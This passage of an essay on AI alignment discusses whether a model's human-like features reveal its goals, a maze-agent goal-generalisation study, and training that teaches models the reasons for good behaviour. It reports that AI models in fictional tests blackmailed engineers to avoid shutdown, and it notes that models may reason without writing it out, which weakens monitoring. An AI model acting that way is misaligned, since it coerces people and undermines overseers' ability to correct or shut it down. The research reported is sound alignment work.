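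Researchers could also look for the concept directly, for example with a linear readout. Nick Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, gave some reason for optimism in 2026 when he argued that most neurons in large language models represent one central concept, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that this doesn't mean interpretability will soon be solved. Researchers can also mislabel features. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), a feature they took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

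A readout also depends on the examples used to fit it. If researchers fitted one to the first three repair jobs, they couldn't tell whether they had found "dry" or "approved". Wentworth also points out that nobody yet knows what kind of object an encoding of human values would be, so researchers might not recognise one if they saw it.

### The same features with opposite weights

Suppose the machine does have an accurate concept of what people value, and researchers can read it out. The machine still need not care about it. Compare two agents with the same features φ, one with weights w and the other with weights −w:

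R₁(s) = w·φ(s)

R₂(s) = −w·φ(s) = −R₁(s)

Whenever the first agent prefers s to s′, the second prefers s′ to s by the same margin. But φ is the same for both. If each agent encodes situations by φ, their encodings will get a perfect similarity score, and any readout that works on one will work on the other. Both agents could also be equally good at answering questions about what people value.

Human-like features are therefore no evidence of human-like aims. Suppose you think a system is nine times as likely to have weights w as −w. If either kind of agent would have learned these features, finding them should leave those odds unchanged. The features do count against a third possibility, that learning what people value was of no use to the system. But it is useful to a language model whatever the model's aims, because the model is trained to predict human writing, and the persona features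 in such models represent villains as well as assistants.

### Which features become goals

To learn about an agent's weights, we have to see how it uses its features, preferably in situations that its training didn't cover. Brown and Young (2026) did this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, with agents that looked for coloured shapes in mazes. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and 96 of the 108 agents then learned to reach a second one. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object it reached first. The objects included one colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on.

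An agent that always gets its reward at a red cross could learn to value red, crosses or both. The agents' choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and in 90 per cent of new pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest.

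Agents also continued to value features from their first goal after training on the second, even if the second goal didn't have those features. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and the new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young model this with weights on features, much like w·φ, and let the agent learn some features faster than others. In a simplified version, training raises the weights on the goal's features until the goal is worth a fixed amount. Suppose this amount is 2, all weights start at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn. After training on a red cross, red and cross each have a weight of 1. A black cross is already worth 1, so training on it next adds only 0.5 to each of the weights on black and cross.

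| Feature | Weight after red cross | Weight after red cross, then black cross | Weight after black cross alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cross | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The agent with two stages of training would prefer a red ring to a black one, although its most recent training rewarded black.

When the researchers fitted the full model only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order mattered less than my example might suggest.

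All the agents had the same network design and learning method, and such networks are known to be biased towards relying on shape. Still, the study is good evidence that an agent's goals depend on which features are salient to it and what it learned earlier, as well as on what its developers reward. It isn't clear whether "good for people" is more salient to a language model than "people will approve".

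### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Developers also train language models in stages. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they were meant to follow, before the usual fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which principles the documents described.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how far such training carries over to new situations. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, AI models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers think Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this largely because their safety training consisted mostly of chat, so when they could take actions, they fell back on what they had learned about AI from general text, including science fiction.

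They tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas:

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
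| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice was the least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. Yet training on it worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies, and the resulting model did better on a broader automated audit. This result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without this step the rate was 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

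These results give some support to step 3, since explaining the reasons for good behaviour seems to pick out a broader concept than examples alone. But none of them comes from a case like the painted ceiling. Anyone who reads the transcript of a blackmail attempt can see what the model did wrong, so a model whose only goal was approval could also pass these tests.

Models trained on the constitution gave different answers when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude believes than when they asked what the models themselves believe. This is a warning about step 4, because a model can evidently learn a description of good values without fully adopting them.

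Seven months later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gave a less encouraging account of Anthropic's experience. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues had found the same problem: training on near-copies of the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits. They found better methods by trying many kinds of data.

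Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. What a model writes may therefore become a poorer guide to what it is trying to do, which makes it more important to examine its internal activity. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate this activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
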